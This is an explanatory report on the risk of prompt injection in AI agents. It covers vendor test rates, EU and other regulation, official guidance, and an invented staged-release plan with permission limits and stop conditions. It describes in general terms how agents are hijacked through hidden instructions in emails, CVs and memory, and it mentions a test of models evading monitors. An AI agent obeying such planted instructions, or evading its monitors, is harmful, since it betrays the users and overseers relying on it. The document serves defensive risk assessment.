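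Even detailed results may describe a different product from the one a customer buys. VentureBeat warns that Anthropic's rates for its browser products were measured with safeguards that companies don't get when they build their own agents on the model through the API. Those companies should use the rates measured without safeguards or run their own tests.

A common test is feasible because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta contributed to the competition paper by Dziemian and colleagues. If every developer published results for the same attacks on each surface, with safeguards on and off, customers could compare products without relying on one company's testing choices.

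### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) comes closest to a legal rule on remaining risk, but its relevant duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Providers must, where appropriate, address listed attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but the general duty is broad enough to cover it.

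Article 9 deals with the release decision more directly. Providers must reduce risks until they judge the remaining risk acceptable, and must test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they choose in advance. Neither article sets a maximum attack success rate.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count, so its provider would have to consider the hidden line in a CV that David C describes. An ordinary assistant that sorts email and books travel usually wouldn't count, even if attackers could make it leak everything in the mailbox. The duties also don't apply yet. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into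 regulated products such as medical devices.

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to test their models against attack, reduce large-scale risks (which the Act calls systemic risks), and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined. Developers who sign must define in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept and must not proceed with a model that exceeds it.

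The code again lets the developer decide what level of risk is acceptable. It also concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An injection that spread between agents and disabled a hospital network might fall under the code, but one that stole €200 from one user almost certainly wouldn't.

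### What official guidance advises

American and British agencies have published non-binding advice that covers more kinds of agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, wrote a general *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) to help organisations identify and reduce risks. The framework states that it does not prescribe how much risk they should tolerate. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), NIST's guide to attacks on AI, says that existing defences don't offer full protection and suggests that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material.

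CAISI's work on agents is at an earlier stage. Its January 2026 request for information, quoted by VentureBeat, warned that agents may be vulnerable to hijacking that could "impact public safety". A request for information collects evidence and opinions and doesn't require companies to do anything. CAISI's earlier experiment with AgentDojo supports adaptive testing but doesn't set a pass mark either.

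In David C's post, the NCSC advises developers to limit an agent's privileges when it handles material from outsiders, so that a stranger's email can't trigger tools the stranger has no right to use. It also advises them to keep detailed logs and investigate failed tool calls, because these may come from an attacker still refining an attack. The NCSC leaves each organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

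OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The first entry is "agent goal hijack", which includes indirect prompt injection. Other entries cover the misuse of tools, excessive privileges, poisoned memory, and attacks that exploit people's trust in an agent. OWASP recommends giving an agent no more freedom than its task requires. A company can use the list to check whether its tests leave out a kind of weakness, but covering all ten entries wouldn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

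This guidance isn't law, but a customer can write it into a contract, and a court may consider it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. A developer who ignored the advice to limit privileges would find it harder to argue that a hijacking was unforeseeable.

### A worked release decision

This invented case shows how a company could combine the four rules. The company has built an agent that reads email, writes replies and pays invoices. It expects the agent to eventually carry out 1 million tasks a day, and assumes that 1 task in 10,000 will contain an attack. In tests, a skilled, adaptive attacker succeeded in 0.2% of attempts to make the agent send a harmful email or payment, and in 0.5% of attempts to distort a summary.

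| Permission | Possible harm from one success | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read and summarise mail | The user misses or misunderstands a message | Include from the first stage |
| Send mail to existing contacts | A contact receives private information | Include from the second stage, with a delay that lets the user cancel |
| Send mail to a new address | A stranger receives private information | Include from the second stage, but software asks the user first and shows the address and attachments |
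| Pay an approved supplier | The loss of up to €200, because software enforces a daily limit | Include in the third stage |
| Pay a new account or permanently delete mail | A very large or irreversible loss | Leave out |

The coverage report shows that the testers never tried attacks hidden in images. The company therefore blocks images from unknown senders until they have.

With 1 million tasks a day, agents would encounter 100 attacks a day. If every attack aimed at a payment, the company would expect one hijacking every five days and an average loss of at most €40 a day. The €200 limit matters more than this average because a criminal who targets a finance clerk can't take more than €200 a day through the agent, and the money can only go to an approved supplier. The company's estimate for payments therefore depends much less on which users the attackers choose.

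In the first stage, employees and volunteers use the agent for four weeks and give it 10,000 tasks a day. They should encounter about 28 attacks. Even if none succeeded, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be 10.1%, so the trial would provide little evidence of the agent's resistance. It is more useful for estimating how often attacks occur, how many false alarms the detectors raise and whether users read the confirmations. To measure resistance better, the company can plant harmless test attacks in the volunteers' inboxes, with their consent. If 3,000 independent test attacks all failed, the upper limit for attacks of those kinds would be about 0.1%.

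The second stage has 100,000 tasks a day, and the third has no fixed limit. Before each stage, the company repeats its tests on the current version and asks outside red-teamers to attack the complete product. A person whose pay doesn't depend on the launch date makes the final decision.

Staged releases have precedents. OpenAI required Astra-based coding agents to pass alignment evaluations before it began using them internally, and it restricted that use at first. Its monitoring system also alerts people who can stop the model's work. Anthropic has published conditions under which it would no longer stand by one of its risk assessments. According to VentureBeat, these include a model scoring above 60% on a test of evading monitors. Neither example is specific to prompt injection, but a company can write similar conditions for it.

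The company in this example writes down its stop conditions before the first stage:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A confirmed payment or data leak caused by an injection | Switch off the permission involved for all users within an hour |
| A reported attack that works in at least 2 of 20 repeated tries | Withdraw the affected permission until tests of the attack and its variations fail |
| Attacks in more than 1 task in 1,000 | Return to the previous stage and recalculate the expected harm |
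| Failure of the monitoring system | Block all payments and outgoing mail until it works again |
| A new model or a major change to the tools | Return to the first stage |

The third condition allows attacks to become ten times as common as the company assumed. The expected loss from payments would then be up to €400 a day, the most the company has agreed to accept. All the responses rely on ordinary software that can remove a permission immediately, because training a more resistant model may take a developer weeks.

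If the agent leaks personal data, European data protection law requires the organisation responsible for the data to tell the authorities within 72 hours of learning about the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. There may be no similar duty to report a small unauthorised payment. The company therefore promises to tell affected users within a day in either case, to send the attack to the model's developer, and to publish the number of confirmed hijackings every three months. Other companies that use the same model could then protect their agents before the attack reaches them.

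The law also leaves gaps in who pays for damage. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A company can be liable for a defect even if an outsider exploited it to cause the damage. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and the loss of private data files, but not purely financial losses or breaches of privacy by themselves. A user whose agent deleted family photographs might have a claim, but one whose agent paid a criminal would have to rely on payment law, negligence or the contract.

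The company decides to refund unauthorised payments up to the daily limit, unless the user has deliberately switched off a safeguard. At the expected rate, this would cost less than €15,000 a year. If attacks became more common or more successful, the cost would rise, and the company would pay it instead of its users.
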